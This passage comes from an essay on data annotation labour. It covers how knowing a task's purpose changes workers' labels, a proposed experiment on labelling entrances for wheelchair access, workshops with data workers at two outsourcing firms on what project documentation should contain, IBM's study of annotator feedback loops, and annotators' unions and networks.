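Röttger and colleagues point out that descriptive annotation may require dozens or hundreds of people per item to give a fair picture of opinion, and mention one project that collected labels from 641 annotators on only 15 examples. The requester also has to keep the individual answers, because a majority vote would discard the differences of opinion that descriptive annotation is meant to capture.

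Telling workers the purpose is riskier in this kind of project because it may change the views the requester wants to record. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found such a change in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Of 213 participants, about half learned that their decisions would train an AI they would face in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others, but responded to offers of $4 to $6 in much the same way. In a second experiment, people also rejected more low offers when only strangers would face the AI.

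The researchers paid a bonus of 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 could cost a participant at most 15 cents. Participants who were training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that the AI was learning from them. People may act more fairly when they feel watched, so the picture might account for some of the effect.

The team reported five more studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, participants kept insisting on fairer splits even after they learned that their decisions no longer trained an AI. If this also holds for data work, telling workers that a new project has a different purpose would not be enough to restore their earlier habits.

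Whether this change spoils the data depends on what the client wants. A person comparing two chatbot answers might prefer the flattering one for herself but think that chatbots in general shouldn't flatter people. If she knows that her choice will train a chatbot, she may choose the blunter answer. That would mislead a company studying what its users enjoy, but it might suit a company deciding how its chatbot should behave. Either company would do better to ask explicitly for the kind of judgment it wants than to leave her to infer it from the purpose.

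### Isolating purpose as guidance

Telling workers the purpose of a task can motivate them or guide their labeling, and experiments need to separate the two effects. Motivation gives people a reason to accept a job, continue with it or work carefully. Any cause they value can motivate them, even if it is untrue or has no bearing on the labels. A purpose guides workers when it narrows down what a label could mean or shows which mistake would be worse, which can help even those who don't care about the cause.

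Chandler and Kapelner tested motivation, as did Rogstadius and colleagues. Balagopalan and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues mainly changed the question workers were asked. The additional group that heard about an office or school was a limited test of guidance. Those workers learned why they were being asked about features, but researchers did not use two competing purposes to change where workers should set the boundary between labels.

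The hypothetical comparison of a self-driving car with a toy shop has a weakness as a test of whether knowing the purpose guides workers' labels, because workers may care more about road safety than about toys. A better test would use two purposes that are equally motivating but call for different labels. For example, workers could label photographs of entrances, with one group told that the labels are for a map for people who use wheelchairs on their own, and another that the map is for carers who push wheelchairs. Both maps would help much the same people, but a single low step might stop someone travelling alone, while a carer could tip the chair over it. Both groups would answer the same question, "Is this entrance barrier-free?", using a rule that doesn't cover low steps or steep ramps.

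Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would be told no purpose, and the other would be told only that the labels will help people who use wheelchairs. That second message is motivating but doesn't tell workers whether anyone will be pushing the wheelchair. Otherwise, every group should see the same thanks, the same label names and messages of similar length. A short pilot could check that workers find the two maps equally worthwhile.

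The photographs should include clear cases, such as a level doorway or a flight of stairs, and entrances that suit one map but not the other. Before the experiment, wheelchair users who travel alone would decide the correct labels for the first map, and carers would decide them for the second. This would avoid the problem in Laux and colleagues' experiment, where the answer key came from one of the sets of instructions.

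As with the toy dogs, if knowing the purpose guided workers, the two groups would differ, here on low steps. If it motivated them, they would make fewer mistakes on the clear cases. Both effects could occur together, and the researchers could measure each separately because they would show up on different photographs.

Everyone should label the same number of photographs for the same pay, so that enthusiastic workers don't contribute more of the data. Researchers should reveal the purpose only after workers have passed the quiz, and report how many in each group leave after that. They could repeat the experiment with a rule that covers low steps, to see whether knowing the purpose still makes a difference once the rule is complete.

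The experiment need not be large. Suppose the share of low steps a worker marks as barriers has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about the same as the spread in Chandler and Kapelner's accuracy scores. It would then take about 63 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two maps at the usual 5% threshold. With four groups and 60 photographs per worker, that would come to 15,120 labels, or about $600 at four cents each. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many workers.

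## Designing project documentation with data workers

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers or requesters decided what workers would be told. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked data workers what project documentation should contain. They worked for two and a half years with the two BPOs from the earlier field studies, Alamo in Buenos Aires and the Sofia firm, which they call Action Data.

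The researchers held 33 interviews with 15 data workers, four managers and ten requesters, interviewing some more than once. Nineteen of the interviews took place in 2019, and the team had already used some of those in its 2020 study. The newer evidence comes from the later interviews and from five online workshops in October and November 2021. Thirteen Alamo workers attended two of the workshops, and 13 workers in Syria, who labelled data for Action Data, attended the other three. The researchers paid participants €15 an hour and provided Arabic interpreters for the Syrian workers.

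### Documents for managers and clients

In 2019 Alamo mostly documented its workers' mistakes. The quality department turned error counts into a scoreboard that the whole company could see. The researchers told management that this conflicted with the firm's stated aim of helping workers develop, and suggested documents explaining the background and purpose of each job. Alamo's co-founder agreed. Nati, the quality analyst from the petrol-station project, took charge of the redesign and asked her colleagues what they needed.

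The result was a wiki, a set of shared web pages, for each project. It covered procedures, tools and good practice, and the company also began to record what product the client was training. Some clients contributed. Pablo, a team leader, described one that checked whether the pages were up to date, added information and shared them internally. Clients that rely on the same pages as the annotators have a reason to keep the rules correct.

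Action Data had no standard documents in 2019. It later built a project database that only managers and clients could open. By November 2021, workers in Syria were doing 90% of its projects. A partner organisation, which the researchers call Ranua, recruited these workers, most of whom knew little English. By then, Action Data had drafted three forms.

| Form | When managers fill it in | What it records |
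|---|---|---|
| Scope of Work | Before work starts, with later updates | Each organisation's duties, payment, deadlines and agreed changes |
| Dataset Documentation | During and after the project | Details of the dataset, which the client can publish if it wishes |
| Post-mortem | After the project | Problems and challenges |

Eva, the founder, wanted the Scope of Work partly to protect against clients who add requirements halfway through a project. Such a record could have helped the Indian annotators whose client rejected their labelling of roadside grass, because it would have shown whether anyone had asked them to separate grass from gravel. But Action Data designed the forms for organisations. According to notes from the first workshop, its labellers received only the guidelines, translated into Arabic, and Ranua contributed only to the post-mortem.

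### Clients in the role of labellers

Three clients, all researchers at a Nordic university, joined the second workshop with Action Data. They were building a system to raise the alarm when someone falls into the water at a harbour, and the Syrian workers had labelled thermal-camera footage for it. Each group wrote cards listing what someone in an assigned role would need to know, and the people who actually held that role then commented on the cards.

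The clients, playing labellers, asked about types of label, edge cases, precision and the desired output. The workshop board also has cards, apparently from the clients, about the project's goal and the implications of the data. The workers added a card about how much they would earn. They also wanted to know about possible harm to the people in the data, and to the mental health of workers who have to look at violent or offensive material. The clients seem to have thought of ethics in general but not of these harms.

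These clients were therefore fairly good at guessing which topics a labeller's instructions should cover. But they were academics who had agreed to spend three hours discussing documentation with the people who labelled their data, so a typical client might do worse. It is also easier to know that labellers need to hear about edge cases than to know which cases they will find unclear. Find-Resolve-Label misjudged which meaning of "fake dog" workers would find obvious, even though it had written the question itself.

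### Ten questions

From the workshops, Miceli and colleagues compiled ten questions that workers wanted a project's documents to answer.

| Question | What workers wanted to see | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the requester? | The client, its products and its history with the firm | Predicting what the client will expect |
| Who else is working on this? | The members of the team | Dividing the work and, at Action Data, estimating pay |
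| What kind of data is this, and where does it come from? | Source, earlier uses, proof that it is legal, warnings about disturbing content | Interpreting items and deciding whether to take part |
| What will the data be used for? | The product that will learn from it | Understanding the purpose, and consent |
| What should be done with the data? | Labels, edge cases, precision, standards for accepting and rejecting work | Choosing labels and avoiding rejection |
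| What tools are used? | Software, channels for communication, place of storage | Doing the work and learning new skills |
| How difficult is the task? | A difficulty rating | Estimating the time needed |
| How much does it pay each worker? | Amount, structure and rules | Deciding how much to commit |
| How has the project changed? | A log with the date, time and author of each update | Following the current rule |
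| What have we learned? | Edge cases, lessons, mismatches between time, effort and pay | Preparing for the next job and giving the client feedback |

The fifth question, about what to do with the data, covers most of what an annotator needs to label the man beside the bicycle. It also combines labelling rules with client expectations, which a requester should explain separately.

The documentation has a separate line for the project's purpose, which workers at both firms wanted included. Some of the Syrian workers also proposed that clients handling personal data promise in writing not to use it for harm. Alamo's workers, who were discussing the project in which they had photographed and doctored identity cards, wanted clear rules for processing and storing sensitive data.

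Like the MTurk survey, this list records what workers want. Ten full answers would make a long document, but Alamo's workers asked for less text and more pictures and video. The surgical experiment gives some support to their preference for pictures, since longer text alone did not reduce errors. The log of changes may be the easiest item to provide. An annotator who returns after a week can read three dated lines much faster than she can compare two versions of a manual.

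### Why pay came first for some workers

The two groups wanted similar information but ranked it differently. Action Data's workers stressed pay above everything else, while Alamo's workers put client expectations and quality standards first.

How the workers were paid explains much of this. Action Data paid by the piece and split the client's payment equally among team members, regardless of how much each had done. Suppose a client pays $600 for a batch that takes six people 20 hours each. Each person earns $100, or $5 an hour. If the client insists on more precise outlines and the job takes each person 30 hours, hourly pay falls to $3.33. Even if the job takes only the original 120 hours in total, someone who works 30 of them earns $3.33 an hour, while a colleague who works ten earns $10 an hour. Under this system, workers' questions about precision, difficulty or team size are also questions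 about pay.

The workers had no say in these matters. The client and Action Data negotiated the price, with Ranua's managers playing a smaller part, and management decided who joined a team. If a job was harder than expected, the managers could ask the client for more money or fewer videos.

Alamo's workers received the same salary whatever the project, but their performance reviews counted their errors. Standards they hadn't been told about hurt them in those reviews, so they wanted to know what each client expected.

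Besides payment, the two sets of workshops differed in who attended. Managers attended both of Alamo's sessions, whereas the Syrian workers had a third session to themselves, which they spent largely on pay. Alamo's workers might have said more about wages in private, since they earned about $1.50 an hour in 2019, which left them below the poverty line. But the Syrian workers had already raised pay in front of managers and clients, so the private session cannot fully explain why they ranked pay first.

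In that session they also said that, because they used free software, they had to share accounts and log their output in a spreadsheet that any of them could read or alter. One participant defended this as a matter of mutual trust, and others replied that they needed better tools. They wanted documents to state the pay for a project but keep each person's earnings private. A firm that opens its records to everyone could therefore create a new problem for the workers it means to help.

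### Where the wikis fell short

Many of Alamo's workers could not open the full wikis. Managers said that clients often asked them to restrict sensitive information, so the pages were either closed to workers or too general to be much use. The workers asked the managers to trust them with complete versions, and pointed out that they could hardly correct a document without knowing what was in it.

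Some workers did not know they could read other projects' wikis. Those who did rarely thought to look there first, because the pages felt remote from their current task. A team leader, himself a former analyst, explained that colleagues shared much of their knowledge in conversation. He suggested keeping at least a simple record of it in a spreadsheet, email or chat.

One worker said that collecting the information to update a page often took weeks. Pablo remembered going from documenting nothing to documenting everything, while the main client kept asking for more. That client supplied 90% of Alamo's projects, so refusing would have been difficult. Sole, another team leader, no longer knew whom she was writing for, because the team now asked mainly what the client wanted to see. The documents were meant to teach workers about their projects, but they had partly become a service to clients,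 at Alamo's expense.

The workshops were limited by who took part. Alamo's management negotiated for months over how many workers could attend, and which ones. It declined the researchers' repeated requests to invite a client. It also turned down a session without managers, citing scheduling. The clients who took part, at Action Data, came from a university, so no commercial client joined its annotators in a workshop.

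Miceli and colleagues did not measure label quality, and they report no case in which a worker's comment changed a client's instructions. Most of the changes they report followed the researchers' advice to management. Action Data started a machine learning course for its workers and wrote project guidelines for them, and Alamo began to describe clients' products. Managers might not have accepted the same suggestions from an annotator. After the workshops, the researchers helped the Syrian workers open talks with Action Data's management.

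They recommend that documents preserve conflicting views instead of forcing a consensus. This suits a post-mortem, where a manager and an annotator may disagree about whether the pay was fair, but it works less well for labelling rules, because a team has to settle on one definition of a cyclist before it labels 50,000 images. A project could apply one rule and record the objection in the log, which would help the client if the rule later turned out to be wrong.

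### Forms and pilot rounds

In CrowdWorkSheets, by contrast, the requester writes the documentation. Díaz and colleagues list questions for requesters about defining the task, choosing annotators, choosing a platform, analysing the labels, and releasing and maintaining the dataset. Requesters have to give the exact instructions, explain how they checked that these were clear, and describe any way annotators could contact them and how it affected the labels. They also have to state what they paid, whether they warned workers of risks, and whether workers can later withdraw their data.

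Workers do not fill in any of this, and they can influence the answers only if the requester consults them. In the worked example that accompanies the questions, an imaginary requester does so. Its staff first label 50 tweets each for toxicity. They then run several small pilots with slightly different wordings, invite comments, and keep the wording that confuses the fewest people. They also tell annotators what the work is for and say that they expect disagreement.

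This procedure is sensible, but the number of complaints is an imperfect guide to clarity. A worker who is sure that "toy dog" means a plaything will report no confusion, even if the requester means a Chihuahua. The requester would also need to check the workers' answers.

*SAM 3*, the 2025 paper on outlining objects in images, answers questions that match those in CrowdWorkSheets almost word for word. Questions about the task came through the vendor, and the paper credits these regular exchanges, and the guideline updates that followed, with reducing repeated errors. On pay, it says only that the vendor set an hourly wage, although the question asks for the amount. Because nobody enforces the form, a requester can describe the labeling thoroughly and still leave out details about pay.

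Traditional annotation projects begin with pilot rounds, like those at the Linguistic Data Consortium, in which disagreements lead to clearer guidelines. According to *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), if an annotator who joins later does badly on gold items, the team may retrain that person or, preferably, improve the guidelines. The paper proposes running the same cycle with language models instead of people. A model could expose a rule that produces the wrong labels, but it would replace only part of what annotators contribute, because it has no pay to protect and no experience of the people in the data.

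Requesters can also consult annotators once the main work is under way. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a collection of citizens' contributions to public consultations in France, five graduate students in political science each worked about 12 hours at €25 an hour. The researchers presented the task live and explained what they expected. A third of the way through, they met four of the five to discuss difficulties, as well as contributions that two annotators had labelled very differently. Meeting at that stage lets annotators and researchers discuss real cases before most of the labelling is done.

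Annotators had more power in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), where negative feedback from any one participant was enough to flag a label for removal or substantial change in the next round. Researchers also watched the annotators discuss their disagreements. This approach suits a requester who wants to learn which categories people find acceptable. A company building an emergency braking system could not drop the label "cyclist" just because one annotator disliked it, but it could promise to answer the objection.

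### Seven annotators with a direct line

The best recent evidence on which annotators get heard comes from IBM. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot searches a collection of documents and answers from the passages it finds. The annotators questioned such a chatbot, looked for better passages and corrected its answers to produce difficult conversations for testing other models.

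Seven annotators worked for IBM and could message or call the researchers at any time. Another 40 worked through a vendor. The researchers met the vendor's representative weekly, sent all their instructions and feedback through that person, and never spoke to those annotators.

In a pilot, both groups produced conversations that were too easy. The researchers then revised the slides and added examples for both groups. They also met the internal group online and gave it extra practice with immediate feedback. The table shows averages per conversation.

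| | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main task | Internal, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

Both groups improved, but the internal group improved far more. Much of the gap comes from the internal group's longer conversations. Per question, the internal group corrected 92% of answers and the external group 71%, a smaller difference than in the raw totals. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal conversations and 69% of the external ones, but the reviewers were the internal annotators.

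Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the gap to closer contact, but acknowledge that the study was not controlled and that pay may have affected quality. The internal annotators earned an hourly wage, while the external annotators earned a fee for each accepted conversation. An external annotator who spent 70 minutes on a conversation instead of 40 would have earned 43% less an hour. The internal annotators also tended to have more experience. The two groups' similar results in the pilot make it less likely that the internal annotators were better from the start, but pay could still explain why they put in so much more work once the task became harder.

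The effect on the instructions is easier to interpret. The internal annotators told the researchers what confused them, and the researchers revised the guidelines and video tutorials for the external group in response. Many faults in the external group's early conversations came from difficulties the internal annotators had already reported. The external annotators could send questions through the vendor, but the researchers never received a comment from them on the tutorials.

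A requester that cannot talk to hundreds of annotators could therefore learn a lot by talking to seven. This works for confusion that everyone shares, such as how to use a search tool. It would work less well for problems that only the larger group has, such as a poor translation or a fee too low for the time required, because seven colleagues paid by the hour would not run into them.

### Speaking from outside the project

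Workers have also built ways to share information without requesters' permission. Turkopticon is a browser add-on that lets MTurk workers review requesters and check one another's reviews before accepting a task. Díaz and colleagues describe it alongside forums such as TurkerNation and MTurkGrind, where workers share news of well-paid tasks and their experiences with requesters. These tools reduce the information asymmetry by telling workers how a requester has behaved in the past. A low rating may push a requester to write clearer instructions, but the requester does not have to read it. A worker who learns that a requester often rejects good work still won't know which label that requester wants.

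Another site, Dynamo, was built so that MTurk workers could campaign together. By 2015 it had produced 22 ideas for action but only two active campaigns.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which spans nine countries, workers become researchers, choose their own questions and decide how to publish the answers. Contributions include Yasser Yousef Alrayes's short film on inadequate training in Syria and Alexis Chávez's report on how MTurk pays some workers in gift cards. Managers cannot veto questions or decide who attends, as they could at Alamo. But clients don't have to reply, and most of the contributions deal with working conditions rather than labelling rules.

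For a related project, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), the African Content Moderators Union and the organisation PersonalData.IO agreed a shared budget and met weekly for seven months. Members contributed what they knew about companies in the supply chain. While preparing a questionnaire, the group discussed the possible answers and adjusted the wage brackets to fit local salaries. Unlike the Latin American workers who received an American list of races, these workers could correct categories that did not fit the people described, because the project was partly theirs.

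The Data Labelers Association in Kenya negotiates with employers. It gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. In *Organizing Across Borders*, its president, Kinyua, describes it as annotators who organised in response to poor conditions and neglect. It has been drafting a code of conduct for employers with Kenyan ministries and a human rights organisation. The code would include fair pay and sick leave, and AFP (2025) also lists freedom of association, breaks and psychological support. In WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, a representative says one employer, CloudFactory, is already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses.

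None of these demands concerns the content of instructions, but another of the Association's aims could affect it indirectly. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the Association wants an end to draconian non-disclosure agreements. Without such agreements, workers could share guides to unclear tasks and describe a bad rule to someone outside the firm.

The Association also ran a survey of pay and conditions with WageIndicator, which *Life After Meta* (2026) describes. In October 2026 it scheduled a webinar, announced by ISOC Live, on the politics of research and journalism about data work.

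The newest initiative, Data Workers United, held its first event online in late November 2026, with more than a hundred people attending. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that the initiative plans to spend two years building an international network and hopes to hold a congress in autumn 2027. One participant asked how to organise where workers have no community yet, and Dachwitz notes that confidentiality clauses often forbid workers to talk about their work. A Venezuelan colleague suggested first talking to others and gathering information. The initiative cites as inspiration the works councils that employees have formed in Germany at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus. German law requires an employer to inform its works council and to consult it on some changes to the work, so a council is entitled to a reply from the employer,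 but not from a client that buys the employer's services.

### Whether workers need authority

The routes differ most in whether anyone has to reply.

| Route | Who may speak | Who must answer | Known change to an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops at Alamo and Action Data | Workers whom the firm allows to attend | Nobody | None |
| CrowdWorkSheets | The requester, which may consult workers | The requester, if it adopts the form | Yes, at *SAM 3*, after questions from the vendor |
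| Pilot rounds with comments | Annotators in the pilot | The requester, by custom | Yes, as a matter of routine |
| Direct contact at IBM | Seven internal annotators | The researchers, in practice | Yes, to guidelines and tutorials |
| Turkopticon and forums | Any MTurk worker | Nobody | None |
| Data Workers' Inquiry | Workers acting as researchers | Nobody | None |
| Data Labelers Association | Members and their representatives | Employers that accept its code | None |

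Critics can argue that consulting workers changes little if the workers have no authority over a document and no paid time to contribute to it. Alamo's wikis largely support this argument. Workers could propose improvements, but managers decided who saw the pages, a dominant client influenced the content, and Alamo's staff bore most of the burden.

For labelling rules, however, getting a reply seems to matter more than having the authority to change the rules. IBM's internal annotators had no power to change the guidelines, but the researchers revised them. In the WingIt experiment, workers who could edit the instructions did no better than workers who could not, until the requester confirmed or corrected their guesses. Only the client knows whether it wants a man beside a bicycle labelled as a cyclist, and it usually benefits from telling workers.

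Questions about pay, purpose and the risk of harm are different, because the client may know the answer and prefer not to give it, or may have to spend money to give a better one. A comment box is unlikely to help with these. The workers who trained Google's chatbot through Appen got a raise after they complained publicly and joined a union campaign. The Syrian workers put pay at the top of their list but had no part in the negotiations that set it.

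The argument for paid time applies to every kind of question. An annotator on piece rates who stops to describe a confusing rule loses money, even if doing so prevents a thousand bad labels. Paying for that time need not cost much. If ten of Alamo's annotators had each spent 15 minutes a day on questions and comments, the extra wages would have totaled $3.75 a day at 2019 rates.

Requesters may still not see the saving, because they do not always pay for the wasted work. IBM's vendor rejected 309 of the external group's 800 conversations. At 30 to 45 minutes each, the rejected ones took about 155 to 230 hours to write. Annotators could have to redo a rejected conversation without extra pay, so unclear instructions could mean unpaid work for people whose comments never reached IBM.

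A contract could shift some of that cost to the client. Action Data's Scope of Work already sets out each organisation's duties, payment and deadlines. In this document, a client could also agree to answer annotators' questions within a day, to pay for the time spent asking them, and to pay again for labels it wants redone after changing a rule. The annotators would need a copy in Arabic to know that they could ask questions.
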